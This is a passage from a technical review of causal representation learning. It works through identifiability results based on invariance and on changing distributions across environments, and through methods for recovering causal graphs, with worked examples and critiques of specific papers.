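The risk is the same in both environments only if the square bracket is zero, which means a = 0 and b = 1. Requiring equal risk therefore selects X2, the effect of the label, and rejects the label's cause.

Keeping the noise constant is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 in both environments and only the variance of X1 changes. Now X1 has a risk of 1 everywhere, as Yao and colleagues require. But X2 also has a risk of 1 everywhere, and any weighted average aX1 + (1 − a)X2 has the risk

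a² + (1 − a)²

in both environments. The lowest of these is 0.5, for the average with equal weights. Non-triviality fails, and minimising the risk leads to a mixture of cause and effect. An environment that changed how X2 responds to Y could expose the mixture.

A code can also support a predictor that works in every environment without retaining the whole block. Yao and colleagues suggest that for classification, sufficiency can mean keeping the information about the label. If the label depends on the sum of shape and lamp, a code containing only the sum keeps all of that information but doesn't identify the two variables as a block. Equal risk leads to block-identifiability only if the researcher separately assumes that non-triviality holds and that the code retains the whole block.

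### Estimating a treatment effect from videos of ants

Yao and colleagues tested equal risk on ISTAnt, a collection of videos from an ecology experiment that Riccardo Cadei and colleagues published in 2024. Each video shows three ants, which sometimes groom one another. The experimenters exposed some ants to a chemical to measure its average effect on grooming. Labelling every frame by hand is slow, so a classifier learns from some labelled videos and labels the rest.

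The labelled videos may not represent the whole experiment, because ecologists label entire recordings rather than random frames. Yao and colleagues simulated this by selecting the labelled data either by experiment (that is, by video) or by the position of the dish. In both cases, they made the task difficult by leaving more data unlabelled than labelled.

They trained the classifier with variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), a method by David Krueger and colleagues that minimises

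λ Var(R_1, …, R_K) + R_1 + … + R_K,

where R_k is the risk in environment k. The second part rewards accurate predictions, and the first penalises differences in risk between environments. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The classifier consisted of DINOv2, an existing image network, followed by a small network with one hidden layer. Yao and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 10,000 and trained with 20 random seeds at each value.

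They mainly measured the bias in the estimated treatment effect, as a percentage of the true effect. If the treatment raises grooming by 10 percentage points, a bias of 100% means the estimate is off by 10 points, so it could be 0 or 20. When they selected the labelled data by experiment, ordinary training gave an average bias of 100%, and V-REx with λ = 100 reduced it to 20%. Increasing λ also improved accuracy at first, but at larger values both accuracy and bias got worse.

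One reason may be that even a correct classifier has different risks in different videos. Suppose it is rightly 99% sure about every frame in one video but only 70% sure in another, where the ants are harder to see. Its cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error, is 0.06 in the first video and 0.61 in the second. With λ = 100, the penalty for this difference is about 7.7, more than ten times the total risk. Training would therefore favour a classifier that does worse on the clear video.

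A researcher with a real experiment would also have to choose λ without knowing the true effect. Yao and colleagues tried estimating the bias on a small but varied set of labelled validation data, and found this a reasonable but imperfect guide. When they selected labelled data by position, this estimate did slightly worse than choosing the model by its ordinary prediction loss, although they judged it more reliable overall. They give the 100% and 20% averages only for selection by experiment and show the position results in a graph.

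Yao and colleagues say that the experiment supports their identifiability theory. It does show that penalising differences in risk can make a causal estimate much more accurate. But a low bias is possible without recovering any latent variables, because the bias depends only on

(average error among treated ants) − (average error among untreated ants),

where the error is the predicted label minus the true one. Suppose the true effect is 5 percentage points. A classifier that misses grooming in 3% of frames in both groups gives an unbiased estimate, because the errors cancel. A classifier that misses it in 2% of treated frames and never in untreated ones is more accurate but has a bias of 40%. Nobody knows the true latent variables in these videos, so the study couldn't compare them with the learned code. The grooming label is also a single yes-or-no variable, and as Bing and colleagues showed,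 many codes can produce the same predictions.

### Does the label cause the features?

The right invariance also depends on the direction of causation. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 50% |
| Ill patients with the symptom | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy patients with the symptom | 10% | 10% |
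| All patients with the symptom | 17% | 45% |
| Patients with the symptom who have the disease | 47% | 89% |

The disease produces the symptom equally often in both hospitals, but the probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease differs between them. IRM would reject the symptom, even though it is useful for diagnosis in both hospitals.

Now suppose the feature is exposure to a toxin that causes the disease. If exposure is more common in one hospital, the chance of disease given exposure stays the same, but the chance of exposure given disease changes. IRM would accept the feature, while a method that required features to have the same distribution given the label would reject it.

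Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn which kind of invariance applies. They consider three causal structures, each with its own condition on the code:

| Causal structure | What must be independent of the environment |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | The code, given the label |
| Some features cause the label, and a hidden variable influences the features | The label, given the code |
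| A hidden variable influences the label and also some features by a separate route | The code |

IRM and the method of Peters and colleagues are based on the second condition. The third condition, that the distribution is unchanged, is the one used earlier for unmatched datasets.

Their method, SaCRL, measures how far a code is from meeting each condition. During training, it minimises the prediction error in the worst environments plus a penalty that depends mostly on the condition closest to being met. After training, it reports the structure whose condition has the smallest violation. The method assumes that a code can meet the correct condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to meet a wrong one. The prediction error is needed because a constant code meets the first and third conditions perfectly.

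The researcher no longer has to specify the causal structure but must still provide labelled environments that differ enough to tell the three structures apart. Behnam and Wang found that the method was reliable with three or more training environments and unstable with two. On simulated data with 5,000 samples, it identified the right structure at least 95% of the time. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it was right in 75–95% of runs. A method that always gave the same answer would have been right on at most three of the five benchmarks.

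They also tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but mostly pointed to the wrong label in the test. SaCRL scored 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. Guessing between the two classes would give about 50%, so even SaCRL still relied on colour.

Difficulties in training seem a more likely explanation for IRM's low score than the one Behnam and Wang give, which is that IRM enforces the wrong condition. The environments differed only in how colour was related to the label, so a code for the digit's shape meets all three conditions. CIRCE, another method in the test, enforced the condition Behnam and Wang consider correct and scored only 10.3%.

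On three standard image benchmarks, SaCRL had the highest average accuracy. On PACS, it scored 64.3%, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength based on accuracy in the test environment, which researchers normally can't do. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and its true causal structure is unknown. SaCRL selected the first structure when the test environment was paintings or sketches, and the second when it was photographs or cartoons. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected even the best-fitting condition.

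## Can environments identify variables by differing rather than agreeing?

The methods so far look for something that stays the same, such as the distribution of shapes or the error of a predictor. A second body of work relies on change. It assumes that the latent variables are independent within each environment and that their distributions differ enough between environments, but it doesn't require any latent variable to keep the same distribution. Yao and colleagues leave this work outside their framework because its proofs rely on "linear independence derived from the statistical diversity" of the datasets, not on a shared property.

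Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved the central theorem. Their model adds an auxiliary variable u to independent component analysis. This is an extra quantity that the researcher observes with each sample, such as a time segment, a class label or the name of the studio. Given u, the latent variables are independent, so their log-density is a sum with one term for each variable:

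log p(z | u) = q1(z1, u) + … + qn(zn, u)

The mixing function can be any smooth, reversible function, but it must be the same for every u.

### Comparing log-densities

Suppose a candidate encoder also returns outputs that are independent in every studio. Each true variable z_i is then some function of the outputs ẑ. Going from z to ẑ multiplies the density by a factor that is the same in every studio, so subtracting the log-density of a reference studio removes it:

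Σ Δq̂_i(ẑ_i) = Σ Δq_i(z_i),

where Δ is the difference between a studio and the reference, and q̂_i is the log-density of output i.

Each term on the left contains only one output, so differentiating with respect to two different outputs, ẑ_j and ẑ_k, makes the left side zero. On the right, the chain rule gives

0 = Σ (Δq_i′ C_i + Δq_i″ P_i),

C_i = ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_j∂ẑ_k and P_i = (∂z_i/∂ẑ_j)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_k).

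The primes denote derivatives with respect to z_i. C_i and P_i describe how the candidate mixes the variables and don't depend on the studio, so every new studio adds an equation in the same 2n unknowns. If 2n studios besides the reference give linearly independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero.

When P_i is zero, z_i can't depend on both ẑ_j and ẑ_k. This holds for every pair of outputs, so each latent variable depends on only one output. No two latent variables can depend on the same output, because the encoder is invertible. Therefore, 2n + 1 environments identify the latent variables element-wise.

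For shape and lamp, five studios are enough:

| Studio | Shape | Lamp | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) | None |
| Second | N(1, 1) | N(0, 1) | C1 = 0 |
| Third | N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | C2 = 0 |
| Fourth | N(0, ½) | N(0, 1) | −z1 C1 − P1 = 0 |
| Fifth | N(0, 1) | N(0, ½) | −z2 C2 − P2 = 0 |

The second and third studios make C1 and C2 zero, and the last two then make P1 and P2 zero. This example meets the condition of Hyvärinen and colleagues' theorem at every value of shape and lamp, although they remark that Gaussian variables with changing means and variances are too simple for it.

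Changing only the means is not enough to identify the variables, because the equations then show that C1 and C2 are zero but leave P1 and P2 free. For example, if both variables have variance 1 in every studio, a rotation alters only their means, so adding more studios of this kind never rules it out.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, describe what remains undetermined in such cases. They assume that the label u affects each variable's log-density only through the weights on k fixed functions of that variable, called sufficient statistics. For a Gaussian variable these are z and z², or just z if the variance never changes. Subtracting log-densities across nk + 1 sufficiently different environments then gives

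T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c,

where T lists the statistics of the true variables, T̂ those of the outputs, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant. If only the means change, T(z) is z itself, so any linear mixing may remain. Khemakhem and colleagues show that A often only reorders the variables once such families are excluded.

Hyvärinen and colleagues train their encoder as part of a classifier that distinguishes real pairs of photograph and studio label from pairs with shuffled labels. With unlimited data, the best classifier's score is log p(x | u) − log p(x), and subtracting one studio's score from another's gives the differences used in the proof. Khemakhem and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder whose assumed distribution of latent variables depends on the label. Their version also allows measurement noise and fewer latent variables than measurements.

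### What independence adds

Requiring the outputs to be independent within each environment excludes many blends that requiring an unchanged distribution allows. The earlier output z1 + (z2 − 0.5)² mixed shape with lamp but had the same distribution in two environments. The independence requirement excludes that encoder because its first output depends on its second, which is the lamp. Ahuja and colleagues excluded such blends by restricting the mixing to polynomials.

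The theorem of Yao and colleagues would add nothing if independence, which all the environments also share, were treated as an invariance. Independence is a property of all the latent variables together, so the invariant block would be the full set, which every smoothly reversible encoder already block-identifies.

The invariance theorem recovers a variable whose distribution is the same in every environment. Here, such a variable contributes no equations, but it can still be recovered if it is the only one. Once the others are recovered, the remaining output must be independent of theirs, and the percentile-matching argument used earlier shows that this output depends only on the unchanged variable. If two Gaussian variables are unchanged, they can still be rotated into each other, so this approach can't separate them.

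### Latent variables that influence one another

Variables that cause one another are usually dependent within each environment. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drop the independence assumption and instead look for the sparsest graph that fits the data. They allow any smooth mixing and any form of causal mechanism, and they don't require perfect interventions.

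In the chain from shape to lamp to exposure, no term of the log-density contains both shape and exposure, so differentiating it once with respect to each gives zero. In general, this cross-derivative is zero exactly when two variables are independent given all the others. The Markov network connects every pair of variables whose cross-derivative isn't zero, which here gives shape – lamp – exposure.

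The earlier linear system gains one unknown for each line, because linked variables contribute their own cross-derivatives. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that the method needs at least 2n + e + 1 environments, where e is the number of lines, so the chain needs at least nine. The equations apply only to pairs of outputs that the candidate's own network leaves unlinked. A candidate that linked every pair would have no equations to satisfy, so the method chooses the network with the fewest lines.

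This recovers the network, but some variables remain mixed with their neighbours. In the chain, the encoder (z1 + z2, z2, z3 + z2) is not ruled out, because its first and third outputs are still independent once the lamp is known. The lamp is recovered separately, but the recovered shape and exposure may each contain some of it. The result is even weaker if shape and lamp are independent and both influence exposure. Shape and lamp then become dependent once exposure is known, so all three variables are linked and any of them may be mixed together.

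Ng and colleagues separate more of the variables by assuming more about the mechanisms. In their main theorem, each variable is a nonlinear function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. For exposure, with noise variance v, this means

log p(z3 | z2) = −(z3 − m(z2))²/(2v) + constant.

Differentiating twice with respect to z3 gives −1/v, so any further derivative is zero. The corresponding derivatives for the lamp are usually not all zero, because the lamp also appears inside the nonlinear function m. Third derivatives can therefore show which variable has no effects. The algorithm fixes that variable's place in the graph and repeats the search among the others, which gives the direction of every arrow.

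| Result | Assumption about the latent variables | Environments for three variables | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | Independent in each environment | 7 | Each variable separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any mechanisms, here in a chain | 9 | The lamp; shape and exposure may contain some of it |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, here in a chain | 14 | Shape and lamp; exposure may contain some of the lamp |

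All three results also require the distributions to change in sufficiently different ways, so the number of environments alone guarantees nothing.

The remaining ambiguity about exposure also appeared in the earlier score-based results with imperfect interventions. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) shows that it is unavoidable when the interventions are imperfect and target single variables. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Ng and colleagues withdrew their claim to have improved on that level of recovery. Their advance is to allow several variables to change at once, without requiring anyone to know which ones.

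They also point out that some earlier results require more knowledge than they seem to. If each intervention changes one variable, knowing which datasets share a target is the same as knowing the targets, apart from the names of the variables. The paired interventions discussed earlier provide this knowledge, even though their targets were supposedly unknown.

The simulations of Ng and colleagues give only limited support to the theorem. With three latent variables and two graphs, the estimates followed the expected pattern, and the algorithm found the right arrows. But the simulated mechanisms were piecewise linear networks. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the third derivatives that the theorem relies on are zero there too. The theorem's conditions therefore can't explain why the runs succeeded.

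Yao and colleagues describe a third group of methods, by Lachapelle, Zheng, Xu and others, whose main assumption is sparsity, meaning few dependencies among the variables. These methods look for an estimate at least as sparse as the truth. Mixing the variables would usually add dependencies, so the sparsest estimate tends to keep them separate. Yao and colleagues see a loose connection with invariance, because a sparse change leaves most variables unaffected.

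### Is variation the common principle?

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a unification based on change in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*. They start from exchangeable data, whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the samples. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first drew a parameter θ at random and then drew independent samples from p(x | θ). If θ can take only one value, this is an ordinary dataset of independent samples, but if θ varies, each draw of θ can represent an environment.

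A causal system has separate parameters for the cause and for the mechanism that turns it into the effect. Reizinger and colleagues prove that variation in just one of these parameters is enough to identify which of two measured variables causes the other. In the earlier example, only the frequency of the disease differed between the two hospitals. If the symptom had caused the disease, the frequency of the symptom and its effect on the disease would both have had to differ. The variation therefore points to the disease as the cause, if no hidden variable influences both.

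In representation learning, the latent variables are treated as the cause and the mixing function as the mechanism. Methods with an auxiliary variable use "cause variability", in which the distributions of the latent variables change while the mixing stays fixed. Reizinger and colleagues show that the same data can also be described using "mechanism variability". Suppose the standard deviation of the lamp doubles in the second studio. The photographs would be the same if the lamp had kept its old distribution and the mixing function had first doubled its value. In medicine, cause variability would suit scans of patients with different conditions, and mechanism variability would suit one patient's condition measured with several instruments.

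It is not enough for the parameters to vary. For one version of the method, Reizinger and colleagues argue that the required rank condition holds almost surely whenever every variable's parameter varies. This is true if the parameters vary independently and continuously, but not if the environments always rescale shape and lamp together, as in the earlier case of linear mixtures.

Reizinger and colleagues also argue that n + 1 interventions can identify both the n causal variables and the independent noises behind them, instead of the 2n + 1 needed if researchers treat the two problems separately. They rely on a claim, taken from Jin and Syrgkanis, that one imperfect intervention per variable recovers each variable separately. This claim conflicts with the ambiguity Jin and Syrgkanis describe, and with the earlier counterexample in which z2 and z2 − z1/2 fitted the same data equally well.

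The two unifications differ in scope. Reizinger and colleagues cover the methods that use auxiliary variables and the discovery of causal graphs among measured variables. They leave the connection with matched views, which Yao and colleagues cover, to future work. They also acknowledge that their framework may not include every method.

Invariance can identify latent variables only if the other latent variables change enough across environments, while identification from changing distributions requires a mixing function that stays fixed or changes in a known way. The rank condition, like non-triviality, has to be established separately for each collection of environments.

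### How much data does recovery take?

All these theorems assume that the researcher knows each environment's distribution exactly. Yao and colleagues leave guarantees for finite samples to future work. The example with five studios shows why such guarantees matter. Suppose the third studio moves the lamp's mean by only 0.01 instead of 1. Its equation becomes 0.01 C2 = 0, which still implies that C2 is zero. But if estimating the densities adds an error of 0.01 to the equation, C2 could be as large as 1. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that a measure of this sensitivity, the condition number of the matrix of differences, could help determine how many samples a method needs. They name one exception to the usual assumption of unlimited data, Lyu and Fu's *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022).

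Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, give explicit error bounds for a simpler model. Both the mixing and the causal relations are linear:

x = Bz, with each latent variable a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.

The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, and there is no measurement noise. Each intervention fixes one or more latent variables at zero, and the researcher doesn't know which ones. For every pair of variables, some environment must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse.

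Fixing a variable removes one direction of variation from the measurements. Suppose one environment fixes shape, a second fixes lamp and a third fixes exposure. In the second, the data vary only along the shape and exposure directions. In the third, they vary only along the shape and lamp directions, so shape is the only direction these two environments share. The section on matched views used the same reasoning to isolate a box's height as the overlap between two blocks. To find out which variables each environment fixed, the method counts the directions that different groups of environments share.

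Because an environment can fix many variables at once, the number of environments has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables, d. Intervening on one variable at a time would require a number of environments proportional to d. With ten environments, each variable can have its own set of five in which it is fixed. There are 252 such sets and none contains another, so ten interventions can be enough for 252 latent variables. The method also needs an ordinary environment with two different noise levels to recover the graph.

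With n samples divided evenly among the environments and p measured features, the typical error in a column of B is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(r log(pn)/n),

where r is the largest number of variables that any environment leaves free. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as much data. Lee and colleagues compare this with an earlier bound by Acartürk and colleagues for interventions on single variables, which shrinks as n^(−1/4). Under that bound, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

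Recovering every arrow correctly is harder, because weak causal effects resemble estimation error. The guarantee requires the smallest nonzero effect to exceed a constant times

√(d² log(pn)/n).

Detecting effects of the same size with twice as many latent variables therefore takes about four times as many samples. These bounds also assume that no two columns of B are too close to parallel and that the latent variables' variances stay within fixed limits. The constants are unspecified, so the formulas show how the required number of samples grows but not how many photographs or cells a particular experiment needs.

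## When can the causal graph be recovered, and what makes the variables causal?

After an encoder has recovered shape, lamp strength and exposure separately, each up to its scale, the researcher still has to work out which of them influences which. An arrow in the causal graph describes what would happen if someone changed a variable, and the joint distribution often isn't enough to determine that, even when every variable is measured.

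Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give an example with two Gaussian quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Two models with opposite arrows fit these numbers exactly:

A → B: A follows N(0, 1), and B = A + noise with variance 1

B → A: B follows N(0, 2), and A = B/2 + noise with variance ½

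Passive observation cannot distinguish the two models, however much data is collected, but they predict different results for interventions. If someone sets B to 5, A still follows N(0, 1) under the first model but follows N(2.5, ½) under the second.

With three variables, the data provide some evidence about the arrows. In the chain from shape to lamp to exposure, shape and exposure are independent once the lamp is known. But the same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if the lamp causes both of the others. Inferring arrows from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph. Faithfulness fails if, for example, shape raises exposure directly and lowers it by the same amount through the lamp.

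### What interventions reveal

A perfect intervention can show whether one variable influences another and whether an influence is direct. If someone sets the lamp at random and the distribution of exposure changes, the lamp influences exposure. If exposure still depends on shape in the new data, shape must also act on exposure directly, because the lamp no longer carries any influence from shape. Two perfect interventions on each variable therefore identify both the variables and the graph, for any smooth mixing function. Varici and colleagues show that a researcher who knows which datasets form a pair can recover the variables without an ordinary dataset, and needs one only to recover the graph.

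Imperfect interventions usually reveal less about the graph than perfect ones. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) describes a search for a linear combination of the learned outputs whose distribution changes in only one of the intervention datasets. A variable without causes changes only in the dataset where it is the target, while any other variable also changes when an intervention targets its causes. Repeating the search among the remaining variables shows which variables influence which, but not whether the influence is direct.

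The method requires that no other combination behaves like a variable without causes. In the earlier counterexample, the lamp was shape plus noise, and the interventions changed only the noises. The difference between lamp and shape is the lamp's own noise, which changes in only one dataset, so the method would produce a graph in which shape doesn't influence the lamp.

Imperfect interventions leave the direct arrows undetermined because they leave each variable mixed with its causes. Adding some shape to the exposure output, for example, creates a direct dependence that the true exposure doesn't have. Yao and colleagues write that the arrows remain undetermined even after each variable has been recovered separately. I think this is mistaken, because with separate variables and a known causal order, a researcher can test whether exposure still depends on shape once the lamp is known, and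 Montagna and Locatello note that the order is enough to find the graph. The undetermined arrows are therefore a further reason to reject Yao and colleagues' corollary on imperfect interventions, which assumes a known order and claims to recover each variable separately.

| What the researcher has | Mixing | What the data show about the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two perfect interventions on each variable | Any smooth, reversible function | All arrows |
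| One perfect intervention on each variable | Linear | All arrows |
| One imperfect intervention on each variable | Linear | Direct and indirect influences, not told apart |
| The same, with sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms | Linear | All arrows |
| Post-nonlinear noise, no interventions | Variables already separate | All arrows, with some exceptions |
| Fixed mechanisms and two extra environments | Variables already separate | All arrows |

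*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) finds the same difference between perfect and imperfect interventions when each intervention changes several unknown variables at once.

### Direction from the noise

The fifth row of the table needs no interventions, but it restricts how causes act. A post-nonlinear model assumes that

effect = γ(m(cause) + noise),

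where the noise is independent of the cause, m is any function that isn't constant, and γ is an invertible distortion like that of a sensor.

To see how this reveals direction, let z1 be the difference between an object's shape and the average, and suppose the photographer gives unusual objects more light by setting the lamp strength to z2 = z1² + u2, with u2 between −1 and 1. A lamp strength of 9 means that z1 is close to 3 or −3, with nothing in between, while a strength of 0 allows everything from −1 to 1. A post-nonlinear model from lamp to shape would take one noise distribution, shift it by an amount that depends on the lamp, and then apply the same increasing or decreasing function each time. Neither step can create or remove a gap between possible values, so the reversed model cannot fit both lamp strengths.

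Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, prove that both directions can fit in only five cases, assuming smooth functions and noise that can take any value. The first is the linear Gaussian case, to which A and B belong. The other four need special combinations of distributions and functions, and none of the five can occur if m isn't invertible. To find the direction in practice, they train two networks to compute a candidate noise term from the two variables that is as independent of the supposed cause as possible. They do this for both directions and keep the one whose noise term passes an independence test. Their earlier work with this model got the direction right in all eight real datasets of a 2008 competition.

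Yao and colleagues choose this model because it is general enough to include others, such as plain additive noise, as special cases. They then show that it survives the ambiguity that an encoder leaves behind. Suppose z3 = γ(m(z2) + u3) and the encoder returns ẑ2 = h2(z2) and ẑ3 = h3(z3), with h2 and h3 smoothly invertible. Then

ẑ3 = h3(γ(m(h2⁻¹(ẑ2)) + u3)).

The outer function, γ followed by h3, is still invertible, the inner function still depends only on the cause, and the noise is unchanged. A model with additive noise doesn't keep its form. If z3 = z2 + u3 and the encoder returns the exponential of each variable, then ẑ3 is ẑ2 times the exponential of u3, so the noise is now multiplicative.

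Yao and colleagues conclude from this that the graph can be found without interventions once the variables are separate. They don't mention the exceptions, although the first one, a linear model with Gaussian noise, describes the chain in their own "nintervention" experiment.

### Two extra environments

Another way to find the arrows is to assume that the mechanisms stay fixed across environments while the distributions of the noise terms change. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that an ordinary dataset and two auxiliary environments are enough to identify a graph of any size if the noise is Gaussian. In 2026, Montagna and Locatello removed the Gaussian condition.

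Suppose A causes B in the first example, so that A = S1 and B = A + S2. The environments change the variances of the noise terms S1 and S2.

| Environment | Variance of S1 | Variance of S2 | Slope for predicting B from A | Slope for predicting A from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| First auxiliary | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Second auxiliary | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |

If B caused A, the mechanism would have to differ in each environment, so a researcher who assumes fixed mechanisms can conclude that A causes B. One auxiliary environment would have been enough to determine the direction for this pair, unless it multiplied both variances by the same number. The general proofs use two auxiliary environments.

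Montagna works with the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density, taken at the point where every noise term equals its mean. Subtracting the matrix for an auxiliary environment from the one for the base environment gives

Q = JᵀΩJ.

J contains the derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the measured variables and is the same everywhere, because the mechanisms are fixed. Ω is diagonal, because the noise terms are independent. With two auxiliary environments,

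Q1⁻¹Q2 = J⁻¹(Ω1⁻¹Ω2)J.

The left side can be computed from the data. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix scales without turning, are the columns of J⁻¹, as long as the diagonal entries of Ω1⁻¹Ω2 all differ. In the example, these entries are 2/3 and 3/2, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first noise term therefore affects both A and B, while the second affects only B, so the arrow runs from A to B.

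The number of environments needed doesn't grow with the number of variables, n, whereas nonlinear independent component analysis needed 2n + 1. Montagna explains that the graph depends only on which entries of J are zero, and that one well-chosen point is enough to determine this.

Montagna and Locatello use first derivatives instead. Suppose x1 causes x2. The slope of the log-density in the direction of x2 differs between the base and an auxiliary environment by

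(∂s2/∂x2) × (the difference in the slopes of the log-density of s2).

The first factor belongs to the mechanism, so dividing the difference for one auxiliary environment by the difference for the other cancels it. The ratio then depends only on s2, so it is independent of x1. The matching ratio for x1 involves both noise terms and normally depends on x2. A variable whose ratio is independent of all the other variables therefore does not cause any of them. The algorithm puts that variable last in the causal order, removes it and repeats the search.

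The theorem assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no hidden variable causes two measured ones, and that the map from noise terms to variables is smoothly invertible. It also assumes faithfulness and requires every noise term to shift in both auxiliary environments. Researchers can detect from the data that some noise term hasn't shifted, but Montagna and Locatello don't determine how much of the graph can then be recovered.

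They tested the algorithm on random graphs of 3 to 20 variables, with 3,000 samples from each of three environments. On average, half the mechanisms were linear and half were random neural networks. They measured error as the share of true arrows that the estimated order gets backwards, which averages one half for a random order. The error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20. Four methods designed for a single dataset did no better than chance, as expected, because a single dataset doesn't determine the order here. All the noise was Gaussian, so these runs don't test the main advance over the 2025 theorem.

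Both proofs assume that the variables themselves are measured. They still hold if each variable is rescaled, because the mechanisms can absorb the change. But photographs mix the variables, so J no longer shows the arrows. The proofs also use a different kind of invariance from the one that identified shape. Shape was identified because two studios photograph the same mix of shapes, which doesn't tell us what shape causes. The proofs assume that B responds to A in the same way everywhere. This is already a causal assumption, and it rules out the reversed arrow.

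### When only blocks are recovered

An encoder may recover shape and lamp only as a block. Yao and colleagues suggest that arrows between blocks can still be useful, citing work on causal consistency by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern. A coarse model is consistent with a detailed one if acting on the detailed variables and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then taking the corresponding action in the coarse model.

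In the chain, shape influences the lamp and the lamp influences exposure. Grouping shape and lamp into one block gives a consistent coarse model with a single arrow from the block to exposure. If shape and exposure are grouped instead, the block and the lamp cause each other, so no acyclic graph describes them.

Causal claims are more ambiguous when the variables are summaries that discard information. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, consider four variables in which X1 causes Y1 and Y2 causes X2. Someone who raises the average of the two X's by raising X1 will also raise the average of the Y's, and will conclude that X causes Y. Someone who can act only on X2 and Y2 will conclude that Y causes X. Jørgensen and colleagues make a similar point about total cholesterol. The total adds up kinds of cholesterol with different effects on heart disease, so the effect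 of raising it depends on which kind rises.

A recovered block avoids this problem because it keeps all the information about its variables. But its individual outputs may not correspond to variables that one can change separately. For example, if a block for height and width outputs area and the height-to-width ratio, changing the area while holding the ratio fixed changes both height and width.

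### What makes a variable causal?

If variables can be recovered from invariances that have nothing to do with causes, Yao and colleagues ask, "so what is exactly causal in CRL?" (causal representation learning). They answer that causality is the language the researcher uses to describe the system. The learned outputs have causal meaning because the researcher states the invariances in terms of causal variables. The resulting model is true if it predicts the effects that people observe when they act.

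They find support in the work of Janzing and Garrido Mejia, who start from a circularity. An intervention on X is supposed to affect only X and its effects, but identifying those effects requires the causal graph. Janzing and Garrido Mejia instead propose starting with a list of elementary actions. X causes Y if each action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation.

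Their example is an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a ball for one of the other color, or add or remove red balls. A swap changes the number of blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. So the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue ones.

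The two views are further apart than Yao and colleagues suggest. Janzing and Garrido Mejia mostly take the variables as given and use actions to define the arrows between them, while the invariance theorem's conditions for recovering variables don't involve actions. The recovered variables may be ones nobody can act on separately. Suppose two diaries record how many hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The diaries are matched views of the same day, so an encoder could recover the hours from them. But the four numbers always add up to 24 (an example Janzing and Garrido Mejia use), so nobody can change the hours of work alone, and the effect of extra work on health can't be separated from the effect of whatever it replaces.

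Jørgensen and colleagues press the objection further with a dialogue about two variables, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 won't affect A. Omar finds an action that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only if it leaves A's distribution unchanged. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that model in the same way. They prove that under such a rule, no experiment can refute any model that fits the observational data. To make a real prediction, the researcher has to say which actions count as which interventions without using the model's success to decide.

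This applies to recovered variables too. An encoder trained on data from studios with different bulbs may identify the lamp and its arrow to exposure. The model could still predict the wrong exposure when someone opens a window, if the camera also reacts to the brighter background. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that identifiability doesn't guarantee correct predictions about actions without further assumptions about actions absent from the data. In their definition, a representation is causal only relative to a set of interventions and a rule for matching actions to them, so many representations of the same system can qualify. Even a constant code, which is the same for every input, qualifies, so researchers need further criteria to choose a useful representation.

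In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask the narrower question of whether a learned output is good enough for a particular causal calculation. They treat the outputs as measurements of the latent variables, and call them causally valid for a calculation if using them in place of the true variables gives the same answer.

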